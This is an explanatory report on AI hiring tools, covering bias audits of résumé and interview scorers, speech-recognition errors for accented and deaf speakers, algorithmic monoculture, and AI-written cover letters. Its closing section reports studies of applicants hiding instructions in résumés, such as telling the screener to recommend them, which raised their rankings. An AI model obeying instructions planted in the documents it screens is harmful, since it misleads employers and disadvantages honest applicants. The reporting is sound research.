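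The last column of the table shows a problem that does not appear in the average gaps. GPT-oss-120b treated the two races almost equally overall, but in 11.7% of pairs it passed one applicant and rejected the other. It passed so few people that, in most pairs where it passed anyone, it rejected the other applicant despite identical qualifications. These decisions went against Black and white names about equally often, so they cancel out in the average. Some may be reactions to particular names, and others may be random. Gao and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero and treated the answers as fixed, but that setting does not guarantee the same answer every time.

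*Minimal But Conditional*, an audit from July 2026, tried to provoke bias in three current models by using weaker candidates, looser instructions and the "culture fit" language that real employers use. The effects of race and gender stayed very small throughout. The models preferred applicants who seemed more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the researchers had constructed the résumés. A modest preference remained when the instructions were casual. One of the three, an open-weight model that anyone can download, also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

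### Why the résumé audits disagree

Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction of bias changed because of alignment training, in which developers teach a finished model how to behave. This training may have taught newer models to avoid discriminating against minorities and led some to favor minority candidates. The explanation is plausible, but they did not compare the same model before and after this training.

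This result also differs from that of *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, in which Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants moderately higher than men and white applicants with the same application. They used a later release of the model than the May 2023 one, looked at teaching jobs, and asked for a written summary and a score from 1 to 5. Any of these differences could have changed the direction of the bias.

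The way a model evaluates applicants also affects an audit's results. Gao and colleagues gave their models one applicant at a time and paired the answers afterwards. A model that receives two applicants together could detect that only the names differ, or could favour whichever comes first. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Puutio and Lin in which ChatGPT processed 2,000 simulated applications and its choices depended partly on their order. An auditor who compares applicants side by side therefore has to run every pair in both orders. Wilson and Caliskan's models instead converted each document into numbers and ranked the résumés by similarity, so training that teaches a chatbot to give fair answers may have had little effect on them.

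Results also vary by job and by cut-off. *FAIRE* (2025) tested five models on ten job categories and found that some rated women's résumés higher in fields such as sales, agriculture and HR. Gaebler and colleagues found that among the real teaching applicants, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to score 5, but less likely to score at least 4. At a cut-off of 3, the groups were about equal. These estimates are imprecise, but they show how an employer could change the apparent direction of bias by moving the cut-off.

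Readers can also misinterpret an audit if they overlook what it compares. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight AI services, some in two versions, by comparing résumés that had names with the same résumés without them. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an underqualified applicant much lower when the résumé had a name. The drop was 20.8 points out of 100 for Black women and 21.4 for white men. It is strange for a name to lower the score this much, but the drops were nearly equal, so they don't show a gap between the two groups.

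Some tests could not have detected bias, because a scorer that gives nearly everyone 90 will do well in any name-swapping test, even though it is useless to the employer. Webster checked for this by sending résumés from the wrong profession to the services. For an HR job, GPT-4o gave the HR résumé 83 and the two mismatched ones 61 and 24, while Grok 3 gave the same three 92, 92 and 89. In the bias test, Grok 3's average scores for two of the three jobs did not change at all with the name. *Minimal But Conditional* included a similar check, which confirmed that its models scored strong candidates higher than weak ones, so its finding of very little bias is more convincing.

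Some disagreements may be noise. Wilson and colleagues found that 21 of 28 sets of fairness results from earlier studies of hiring software included no estimate of how much the numbers might vary. All audits of this kind also cover only what the researcher thinks to change. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that successive versions of several models got better at matching people to jobs, but bias related to applicants' educational background persisted.

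### One vendor and many employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that employers were using. The data covered recommendations that the company pymetrics made from December 2018 to December 2022, for 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

The pymetrics tool assessed applicants through 12 or 16 online games, not résumés or interviews. The games were designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in its database. The tool recommended applicants who played enough like the employees. About 42% of applications did not get a recommendation, and employers usually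 rejected those.

The tool passed the four-fifths rule for every racial group when the researchers pooled all 1,746 positions. But when they looked at positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, explains how pooling can hide these failures. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns can cancel out.

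The summary also says that such tools increase racial bias. The study cannot show that, because it does not compare these employers with similar ones that hired without the tool. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, which adds uncertainty.

The study also examines systemic rejection, in which a person fails at every position they apply for. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If four employers each rejected 42% of applicants independently, only about 3% of people would fail at all four (0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42). The researchers calculated this more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and found more systemic rejection than independent decisions would produce, however many applications people made. Among people with ten applications, 4% failed at every position, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

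Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad performance could affect that person's applications to every pymetrics client during that time. Different employers' models could weigh the results differently. In rare cases, two employers used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other.

Differences in applicant quality could also explain part of the pattern, since a weak applicant may fail at several employers even if each has its own method. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicant quality. For comparison, they analysed Kline, Rose and Walters' experiment, where rejections looked independent. But that experiment used invented résumés designed to be about equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would make real rejections cluster. The comparison therefore cannot show how much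 of the clustering came from employers sharing a vendor.

In a simulation, Pymetrics scored 939 of the applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. The researchers then assumed that people applied at random to positions related to the ones they had actually chosen. It took 25 applications per person to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

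Philosophers and economists disagree about how harmful a shared algorithm would be. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models a market in which employers take turns hiring their favourite remaining candidate, and those that use the algorithm all get the same ranking. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that rejection by one employer in this market does not mean rejection by all. Each hire removes a competitor, so the person ranked fortieth gets the fortieth job. This point applies less well to pymetrics, which used a fixed cut-off, because someone below the cut-off stays below it no matter how many competitors find work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* also argues that many separate algorithms could shut out a racial group as thoroughly as one.

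Systemic rejection could also happen when many employers share a résumé scorer or an AI interviewer, although this study measured neither. The risk would depend largely on how much of one application is reused in the next. Applicants can rewrite a résumé for each employer, but a stored interview, like a pymetrics result, can be reused without changes. The Vancouver non-profit, for example, sent each applicant's recording to all of its partner firms.

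### Interview answers with the names changed

Gaebler and colleagues' audit covers interviews as well as résumés. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, including 801 with both a résumé and recorded answers from a one-way interview. They transcribed the answers, then changed names, pronouns, titles and colleges to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. Eight language models, all available by April 2024, then scored the versions.

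The models generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones. The researchers describe the differences as moderate. In a rare direct comparison of scoring résumés with and without interview answers, they reran GPT-3.5 on the résumés alone and found the same pattern. This suggests that the effect of names on the model's ratings did not depend on the interview.

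The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what was left of either the résumés or the transcripts. The remaining clues might include a job that mostly women do, or a turn of phrase. Removing the names had little effect on the differences in selection rates between the real groups of applicants. A scorer can therefore pass a name-swapping test and still treat groups differently because of something else in the text.

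Rao and colleagues tried to separate the effect of names from that of language. They recorded one-way interviews with 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland, and replaced names and places in the transcripts with neutral labels. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 scored the 194 usable transcripts on a five-point scale. The table gives GPT-4o's median scores from their paper.

| Quality scored | Indian transcripts | UK transcripts |
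|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Positive impression | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| Self-promotion | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| Storytelling | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The researchers next took 50 of the Indian transcripts and gave each one eight different names, which signalled gender, caste, and a northern or southern background. Caste and region had no significant effect on GPT-4o's scores. Gender slightly affected two of the four scores, but the effect disappeared in a follow-up test. Changing only the names therefore barely moved the scores, although scores had differed between the two countries when the transcripts had no names.

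Language style explained part of the gap. Both models gave lower scores to transcripts with longer sentences and to those that were easier to read according to a standard formula based on sentence length and word length. When sentence length is the same, the formula rates text with shorter words as easier, so the models seem to have given higher scores to long words in short sentences. However, sentence length and readability are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. After the researchers accounted for these and other features, UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher for hireability and 0.83 higher for storytelling.

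Other differences between the two groups may explain part of the score gap. The Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while half of the UK group were 30 or older and many probably had more work experience to talk about. The UK group all spoke English as a first language, so transcription errors may have affected the Indian answers more. To attribute the gap to bias in the scoring, we would need to know that the two groups' answers were equally good.

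### How repeatable the scores are

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested whether language models grade interview answers consistently. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played an interviewer at a large technology company and graded answers to ten common questions, such as one about a past failure. The test repeated each request 10 to 50 times, producing 4,600 ratings.

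| Rating | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|
| No hire | 0.0% |
| Leaning no hire | 14.0% |
| Leaning hire | 77.2% |
| Hire | 8.4% |
| Strong hire | 0.4% |

The paper's main result is that the models used a five-point scale as if it had about two points. This figure is based on entropy, a measure of spread defined as H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of ratings at each level. The effective number of levels is e^H, which is 5 if the ratings are evenly spread and 1 if they are all the same. Here H is 0.707, so the effective number is 2.03. The models regularly used three levels, but one was so common that the ratings carried about as much information as an even split between two.

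The narrow range of scores may be due as much to the answers as to the models. All ten answers came from a popular collection of samples for people preparing for interviews, and a good human interviewer might also put ten respectable answers in the same category. Human recruiters bunch their scores too, as they did in the trial of one-way interviews. The test should have included some terrible answers and some brilliant ones, for the same reason that Webster needed mismatched résumés.

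The same caution applies to the repeatability figures. Both this audit and Webster's used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers or résumés rather than from noise, so a value of 1 means perfect consistency. For interview answers, the nine models ranged from 0.16 to 0.85, and only one exceeded 0.75. For résumés, ten of Webster's 13 model versions reached at least 0.75.

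The résumé scores may look more reliable partly because the materials were so different. Webster's résumés ranged from highly qualified to clearly underqualified, while the interview answers were all samples meant to be good. A narrower range of quality lowers the correlation even if the scorer is equally noisy. For example, if random noise has a variance of 0.1 and the true quality of the résumés has a variance of 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.90. With the same noise, if the true quality of the interview answers has a variance of 0.05, the correlation is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.1), or 0.33.

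GPT-5.4-mini had a correlation of only 0.34 for interview answers, although its average ratings hardly differed between questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest correlations for résumés, at 0.90 or more, but the standard deviation of its scores for the underqualified résumé was almost 30% of their average. A fair comparison would use résumés and interview answers from the same applicants and report the noise in points.

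*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* also warns that changing models could reshuffle applicants. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro ranked ten answers quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.25. But each answer was to a different question, so this shows that the models graded different questions strictly, and is little evidence of how they would rank ten people who had answered the same one. More worryingly, GPT-5.4-pro always graded the answers about conflict and tough feedback "leaning no hire", while GPT-5.4-mini always graded them "leaning hire". An employer that set its cut-off between those grades would reverse its decisions on those answers by switching models.

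An employer can cheaply reduce noise in interview scores by scoring each transcript several times and taking the average. If single scores of the same transcript have a correlation of 0.34, averages of five have a correlation of about 0.72, according to the standard formula 5r ÷ (1 + 4r). Averaging does not reduce bias. It also does not remove variation in the interview itself, because repeating the conversation would require the applicant to sit through it again.

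### What a transcript cannot test

Suppose Joanne Pruitt, asked about a difficult shift, says, "We was two drivers short, so I rung round till I got cover." An auditor can change her name without changing her answer, but to find out whether her dialect affects the score, the auditor has to reword the answer, perhaps to "We were two drivers short, so I phoned around until I found replacements."

An auditor can rewrite an interview answer from dialect into standard English without changing the facts, but the result is a different answer. If the score rises, the model may be penalising the dialect, or it may be rewarding clarity, which could matter if the job involves writing to customers. The auditor could ask people to judge whether the two versions are equally good, but those people may also dislike the dialect. Speech is harder to audit this way because accent, rhythm and hesitation are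 part of every answer. Résumés have the same problem to a lesser extent, since people write them in a more uniform style and often with help.

All of the interview audits above tested how software scores existing answers, but an AI interviewer also shapes the answers through its follow-up questions. If it gives Pruitt fewer chances to add detail, she could lose out even if the scorer grades her transcript fairly. Auditors would miss this problem however many names they tried on the transcript, because the conversation is already fixed.

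To test the whole process, researchers would need matched speakers in live interviews. They could invent work histories and teach each one to speakers of different backgrounds, who would tell it in their own words. Each speaker would do the interview several times, because sessions with the same person can go differently. The researchers would record the follow-up questions and final score from each session. They could then have the software score a corrected transcript, to see how much of any gap in scores came from speech recognition errors. They could also ask independent experts whether the speakers had conveyed the same facts.

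Such an audit would need many speakers, because more sessions with the same few people would not make up for a shortage. For example, scores might have a standard deviation of 0.3 points between speakers and 0.4 points between sessions with the same speaker. With 200 sessions per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups would then be about 0.19 points if each group's sessions were split evenly among five speakers, and about 0.08 points if they were split among forty. With only five speakers per group, an auditor could easily mistake one person's manner for the effect of a dialect.

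None of the three interview audits did this, because they all started from written answers or recordings. Two earlier experiments each included part of the design. Stuart and colleagues ran 180 complete interviews with applicants whose true abilities they had set in advance, but the applicants were language models that typed their answers. Lau and colleagues had real people talk to an avatar, but measured how fair the process felt to them, not how the software scored them.

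## Accents, disability and follow-up questions

Unlike résumé scoring, a voice interview can spoil a good answer before the software grades it. Speech recognition may transcribe the applicant's words incorrectly, the software may misjudge when she has finished speaking, and the interviewer may ask a follow-up question about the wrong thing.

### Counting misheard words

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. Researchers compare the software's transcript with an accurate human one and count the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words). They divide the total by the number of words the person said.

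Suppose Joanne Pruitt tells the parcel company's AI interviewer, "We used telematics to replan the routes whenever a van broke down." (Telematics is vehicle-tracking technology.) The transcript reads, "We used tele magic to replan the routes whenever van broke down." The software substituted "tele" for "telematics", inserted "magic" and deleted "a". Three errors in the 12 words she spoke give a word error rate of 25%.

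The missing "a" is harmless, but the other two errors could lower her score. Suppose the grader gives 0 for route technology if the applicant names none, 1 if she names some, and 2 if she also explains how she used it. Pruitt's real answer deserves a 2, but the transcript might get a 0. If the software had instead dropped "the" and "a" and written "break" for "broke", the word error rate would still be 25%, but she would get a 2.

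A good language model might infer what "tele magic" meant. Technical terms are not always the hardest words to recognise. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) found lower error rates for medical terms than for words overall in two datasets, though the two measures are not directly comparable. A live AI interviewer could also ask Pruitt what "tele magic" is, which would let her correct the mistake. If it moves on to the next question instead, she never learns about the transcription error.

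### Whose words get lost

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that commercial speech recognition systems made significantly more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, even when both said identical phrases (cited in Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, *Lost in Transcription*, 2026). *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four services on recordings of people from the American Pacific Northwest, including members of the Yakama, a Native American people.

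| Service | White | African American | Chicano | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 23% | 21% |

The choice of service matters as much as the speaker's background. Amazon's error rate for Chicano speakers, its worst group, was lower than any other service's rate for white speakers. An employer could therefore reduce errors for everyone by switching to Amazon, but Amazon's rate for Chicano speakers was still almost twice its rate for white speakers.

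Gaps also vary between sets of recordings. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) found far more errors for men than for women in one dataset. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which counted errors in individual speech sounds, found no consistent difference between men and women in three others. The first paper excluded noisy recordings, but employers must also assess applicants who live on busy roads.

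Hirevue's *2025 Explainability Statement* reports an average error rate below 10% for recorded interviews in US English, and rates of 7% to 10% for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. It gives no figure for non-native speakers. The Guardian reported in May 2025 that one company's error rate rose to between 12% and 22% for non-native speakers, and was highest for speakers from China. ACS's *AI in hiring risks harm at unprecedented speed and scale* names the company as Hirevue. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* cites Microsoft's rule of thumb that an error rate of 5% to 10% is good, 20% is acceptable and 30% or more is poor.

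These figures don't cover Hirevue's newer AI Interviewer, which holds a conversation. According to Hirevue's *AI Readiness Guide*, it uses a different transcription service, from ElevenLabs. It can also score an applicant's spoken English, including fluency and pronunciation. Scoring speech may be reasonable for call-centre work, but for a job with little talking it could penalise an accent or a stutter that is irrelevant to the work.

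### From transcription errors to scores

Biased transcription does not always produce biased scores. In *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2024) transcribed mock video interviews from two groups, of 1,014 and 414 people, using one human method and four automatic ones. The commercial services were biased in nearly all comparisons by first language, race and gender. The researchers then trained scoring models on each kind of transcript and found no meaningful bias in the scores.

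This is the best evidence against assuming that every misheard word lowers an applicant's score. A broad quality such as communication is judged from many words, so a few errors may hardly matter. But a grade for one technical skill can depend on a single word, as Pruitt's did. The interviews were also already complete, so a misheard answer could not lead to a bad follow-up question. The comparisons did not include deaf speakers or people who stutter.

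Transcription errors can affect human reviewers too. Kadoma and colleagues showed 207 Americans one-minute clips of talks by South Asian men, with AI-generated voices in either an American or an Indian accent. Some clips had accurate subtitles, and others had subtitles from Google Meet, the worst of seven services they tried, which averaged a 31% word error rate on clear audio. Faulty subtitles lowered ratings of the speaker by about half a point on a five-point scale, whichever accent the speaker had. A recruiter who watches a recording with bad captions may therefore mark the applicant down for the software's mistakes. This would happen more often to people whose accents the software handles badly, even if the recruiter had no bias against those accents.

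### The complaint against Intuit and Hirevue

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on behalf of D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent. The events below are her side of the case, from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025).

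D.K. had worked five tax seasons for Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and had earned a bonus in each. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit invited her to a Hirevue video interview with timed questions. She asked for captions typed by a person, and Intuit replied that the software had subtitles she could turn on. When she started the interview, she found no such option and had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her, and six weeks later she received feedback advising her to "practice active listening" and give more concise answers.

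D.K.'s lawyers argue that Hirevue's speech recognition probably mistranscribed her answers and lowered her score. They cite Robin Zhao and colleagues (2024), who found that several systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. They also say that Intuit had seen this problem before, when its software for monitoring customer calls wrongly reported that she had strayed from her script. Intuit responded by moving her from phone calls to text chat.

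Both companies told HR Dive the complaint is entirely without merit. Hirevue's chief executive said Intuit had not used an AI-based Hirevue assessment, and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Hirevue is right, there was no AI score for speech recognition to distort. D.K. inferred that there was one partly from the generic wording of the feedback, which is weak evidence. Her claim about captions does not depend on AI scoring, because recorded spoken questions without captions are a barrier to a deaf applicant either way. Public Justice, one of the organisations representing her, gives no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and neither agency appears to have announced one.

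### Pauses, time limits and eye contact

Voice agents commonly treat a silence of a certain length as the end of an answer. If the limit is one second, an applicant who needs two seconds to plan a sentence, or who stutters and gets stuck on a word, will hear the next question before finishing. The transcript then contains only part of the answer, with nothing to show that the software cut it off. A longer limit makes the conversation slower for everyone. A button that applicants press when they have finished would avoid the problem.

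Time limits also put slow speakers at a disadvantage, which is unfair unless the job requires fast speech. In two minutes, someone who speaks 150 words a minute can say 300 words, while someone who speaks half as fast can say only 150. Hirevue recommends that employers allow unlimited preparation time and unlimited attempts at each question, but employers choose the settings.

Eye contact can count against autistic applicants in any interview. Colin Killick of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network says employers routinely turn down qualified autistic people over it. He was commenting on a complaint the ACLU (2026) filed in October against Criteria Corporation, another seller of hiring tests, mainly about a test in which applicants identify emotions from faces. The complaint also raises concerns about the company's AI video interviews. A scorer that reads only transcripts, as Hirevue says its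 scorer for recorded interviews does, ignores eye contact, but a recruiter who watches the recording may not. Software that infers emotions from applicants' faces would be worse, and the EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace.

### Where software can be easier

Some disabled applicants may do better with an AI interviewer than with a person. It can wait through a long pause without looking impatient and repeat a question as often as necessary. Applicants also don't have to travel or keep a fixed appointment, which helps people whose pain or fatigue varies through the day. PSG's voice agent was available at any hour, though it had technical failures in 7% of the transcribed interviews. These advantages are plausible, but much of the argument for them comes from companies that sell AI interviewers, and employers have to switch on the settings that allow long pauses and repeated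 questions.

Hirevue also lets applicants opt out of AI scoring, in which case a recruiter rates the same recorded answers on the same scale. Applicants who opt out still face the time limits and missing subtitles. Asking for an exception also carries a risk. D.K. feared that asking to skip the interview would hurt her chances, so she didn't ask. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) describes research in which candidates often hid or played down a speech difference for fear of discrimination. If an employer gives everyone captions, extra time and the option to type, nobody has to disclose a disability to get them.

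### A second chance to answer

Adaptive follow-ups can help an applicant improve on a poor first answer. If Pruitt says only "I've run a few shifts", an interviewer with fixed questions has little to grade. One that asks how many drivers she had, and what she did when one called in sick, may find out that she is good at the job. This helps people who are nervous or unused to promoting themselves. After an outside audit in 2020, Hirevue found that applicants from ethnic minorities were more likely to give recorded answers too short to score, such as "I don't know", which follow-ups could have given them a chance to expand.

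But follow-ups also make applicants harder to compare. Suppose each question has an independent 50% chance of drawing out the evidence the grader needs. An applicant who gets one question has a 50% chance of receiving credit, while one who also gets two follow-ups has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Two equally able people can therefore get different grades because one had more chances. Follow-ups can also unfairly hurt the applicant who gets them, when the interviewer exposes one person's exaggeration but doesn't question another's.

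These differences become discrimination if they correlate with accent or disability. If an AI interviewer mishears one applicant, it may use its follow-up questions to clear up transcription errors, while another applicant uses the follow-up questions to add achievements. Both transcripts would contain the same number of questions.

PSG's voice agent followed the interview guide more consistently than the company's human recruiters did. But it still left topics out of many interviews, so adaptive AI interviews remain much less uniform than interviews with a fixed list of questions.

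### Tying follow-ups to the scoring criteria

One remedy is to standardise the reason for asking a follow-up question instead of its wording. For example, an employer could allow up to two follow-ups on any criterion for which the applicant has not yet given evidence. Applicants would get different questions but a similar chance to show that they meet the criteria.

Stuart and colleagues tested part of this idea by comparing four versions of their text interviewer on 30 simulated applicants. The versions given the scoring rubric changed the grader's assessments more than those without it, which suggests that they asked more relevant questions. Also giving the interviewer the grader's current assessments made little difference. But a changed assessment is not necessarily more accurate, so this comparison shows only that the rubric influenced the questions.

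The researchers also tested the grader without evidence by adding an irrelevant criterion to each applicant's rubric, such as a sales skill for a machine-learning engineer. The grader should then give low, medium and high ability a probability of one third each. The grader they chose for the interviews stayed within 4 percentage points of that in 80% of tests. In the rest, it leaned towards some level of ability without evidence. Pruitt could therefore get a grade for shift leadership even if the interviewer never asked about it. A safer report would mark such criteria as "not asked".

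The simulated applicants all typed, so the experiment could not show whether follow-up questions are fair to people with accents or speech disabilities. Employers could check this in real interviews by comparing how many follow-ups each group gets, how many of those only correct misheard answers, and how many criteria still lack evidence when the interview ends.

### What typing solves

A text-only interview removes some of these problems and leaves or adds others.

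| Problem | In a text-only interview |
|---|---|
| Misheard words | Gone, unless the applicant dictates |
| Judgements of accent, voice or eye contact | Gone at this stage |
| Interruptions during pauses | Gone if the applicant decides when to send |
| Spoken questions without captions | Gone |
| Time limits | Remain if the employer sets them |
| Penalties for dialect or second-language English | Remain, and spelling may now count too |
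| Unequal follow-ups | Remain |
| Difficulty typing or reading | New |

Typing would have solved D.K.'s problem with captions, but Quartz points out that chatbots can burden people whose disabilities prevent them from typing for long. Differences in language also remain in text. In Rao and colleagues' audit, Indian and UK transcripts got different scores even without names or voices.

Letting every applicant choose between speaking and typing would help more people than offering either format alone. The employer would then have to compare spoken answers with typed ones, which tend to be shorter and tidier. It could have the same people answer similar questions both ways and check whether one format gets higher scores.

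## How applicants use AI against each kind of screen

A good cover letter helps an employer judge an applicant only if weak applicants find such a letter harder to write than strong applicants do. Economists call this signalling, a theory Michael Spence set out in 1973. Someone who knows the work can quickly explain why she suits the job, while most people who don't know it won't spend the hours they would need to sound as convincing.

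Suppose an employer has 200 applicants, half of them strong. If 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones send a polished letter, the employer gets 100 polished letters, 80 of them from strong applicants. An applicant who sends one therefore has an 80% chance of being strong. Then everyone starts using a chatbot, and the shares sending polished letters rise to 95% of strong applicants and 90% of weak ones. Now 95 of the 185 polished letters come from strong applicants, so the chance falls to about 51%, barely better than the 50% from picking at random.

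AI doesn't necessarily have this effect. If only people who know the work can get much out of a chatbot, the shares might become 95% and 20%, and a polished letter would mean an 83% chance.

### What happened to cover letters

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) tested which of these happens in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. They recruited 343 people to write pitches, about half for jobs in data science or management consulting and the rest for start-up ideas. Each person wrote about one field they had worked in and one they had not, first without help and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing in those fields estimated how likely each writer was to have relevant experience.

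ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. The pitches got better but also more alike, and evaluators became more interested in paying for other evidence, such as a background check. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that using ChatGPT well requires some English, and that experts at least know the English terms in their field.

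The writers always produced the ChatGPT version second, so some of the improvement may come from making a second attempt. The evaluators also knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with, whereas employers rarely know this. The experiments took place in 2023, when chatbots wrote much worse than they do now.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short, mostly remote jobs, gave paying members a button that wrote a cover letter for whichever job they were viewing. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured how closely the words in each letter matched the job post. After the launch, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the button. Employers could not tell the two kinds apart, so applicants who tailored their own letters got less credit for doing so.

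Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. This helps established workers and makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. The button may not have caused all of this shift, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier.

Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the same site. Before chatbots became common, tailoring a letter better by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job. Their paper, *Making Talk Cheap*, also simulates a market in which letters carry no information. Employers in that market hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

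Cui and colleagues found no change in how many people employers hired or how much they paid them. This is consistent with the simulation, since a market can fill the same number of jobs with different people. But the signal collapses completely in the simulation, while in the real data tailored letters were still somewhat associated with callbacks.

### When software reads what software wrote

People read the letters in those studies, but a résumé scorer might reward AI-written text even if a person would not. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters to go with 500 CVs, and had nine of those models score the applications out of 10.

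When the evaluators saw only the cover letters, they scored those by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above average and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, 0.53 points below. Once they also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Some models favoured their own letters, though Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such preference. The evaluators most rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement. Much of the preference for certain models is therefore a preference for a style that another model could copy.

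To test whether this could change a shortlist, the researchers gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters from one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst pairing, the difference between the models pushed 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates off the shortlist. About two more lost their places even when everyone used the same model, because adding a letter changes the order of candidates with similar scores. The worst case also requires every stronger candidate to use Llama-3.1-8B. Pagan and colleagues worry about applicants who cannot afford a better model, but commercial chatbots have free versions too.

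The effect may be larger for résumés. Pagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones written by people 67% to 82% of the time. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. Applicants usually can't tell which model an employer uses.

Commercial products seem to have similar problems. For *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026), the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. It sent the same CV to ten identical vacancies and got different scores. On Talenteria, the scores varied enough to decide whether the applicant was interviewed or rejected. Both platforms also gave higher scores to a CV written by ChatGPT, even though that CV did not name the applicant's employers or university.

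ChatGPT had based that CV on the wording of the job description, so the platforms may have rewarded matching words, as résumé scorers always have. A person who copied the advertisement might have done just as well. The test also covered only two kinds of job.

AI help can make a résumé score more or less accurate. Joanne Pruitt scored 65, below the cut-off of 70, partly because she forgot to mention that she works weekends. A chatbot that compared her résumé with the advertisement would probably have flagged the omission, and correcting it would have raised her score to 75. The chatbot would be just as likely to suggest mentioning weekend work to someone who has never done any, and adding that false claim would make their score less accurate.

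### Hidden text in résumés

Some applicants hide text in their résumés that software can read but people cannot see. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company, and found hidden text in about 1% of them. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text listed extra skills or experience. Only about 140 résumés, or 7 in every 10,000, contained instructions to the software, such as to recommend the applicant.

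In the longest-running dataset, the share of résumés with hidden text rose from 0.6–0.8% before 2024 to about 1.2% that year, then fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Applicants hid text before chatbots existed, because hidden keywords could also fool earlier scorers. These figures are approximate because about 14% of the résumés the detector flagged were probably innocent.

Instructions hidden in a résumé can improve an applicant's ranking, at least with some models. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. When all ten were equally qualified and one résumé contained an instruction to favour its author, that applicant rose by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the advantage disappeared once about 80% of applicants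 included such an instruction.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, an applicant who used such tricks and had half the experience of the best candidates rose by an average of 6.5 places. If the five better candidates would otherwise take the top five places, that is enough to move someone from about eighth place to first or second. The researchers conclude that the tricks work less well when applicants differ in quality, but their results are more worrying than that suggests.

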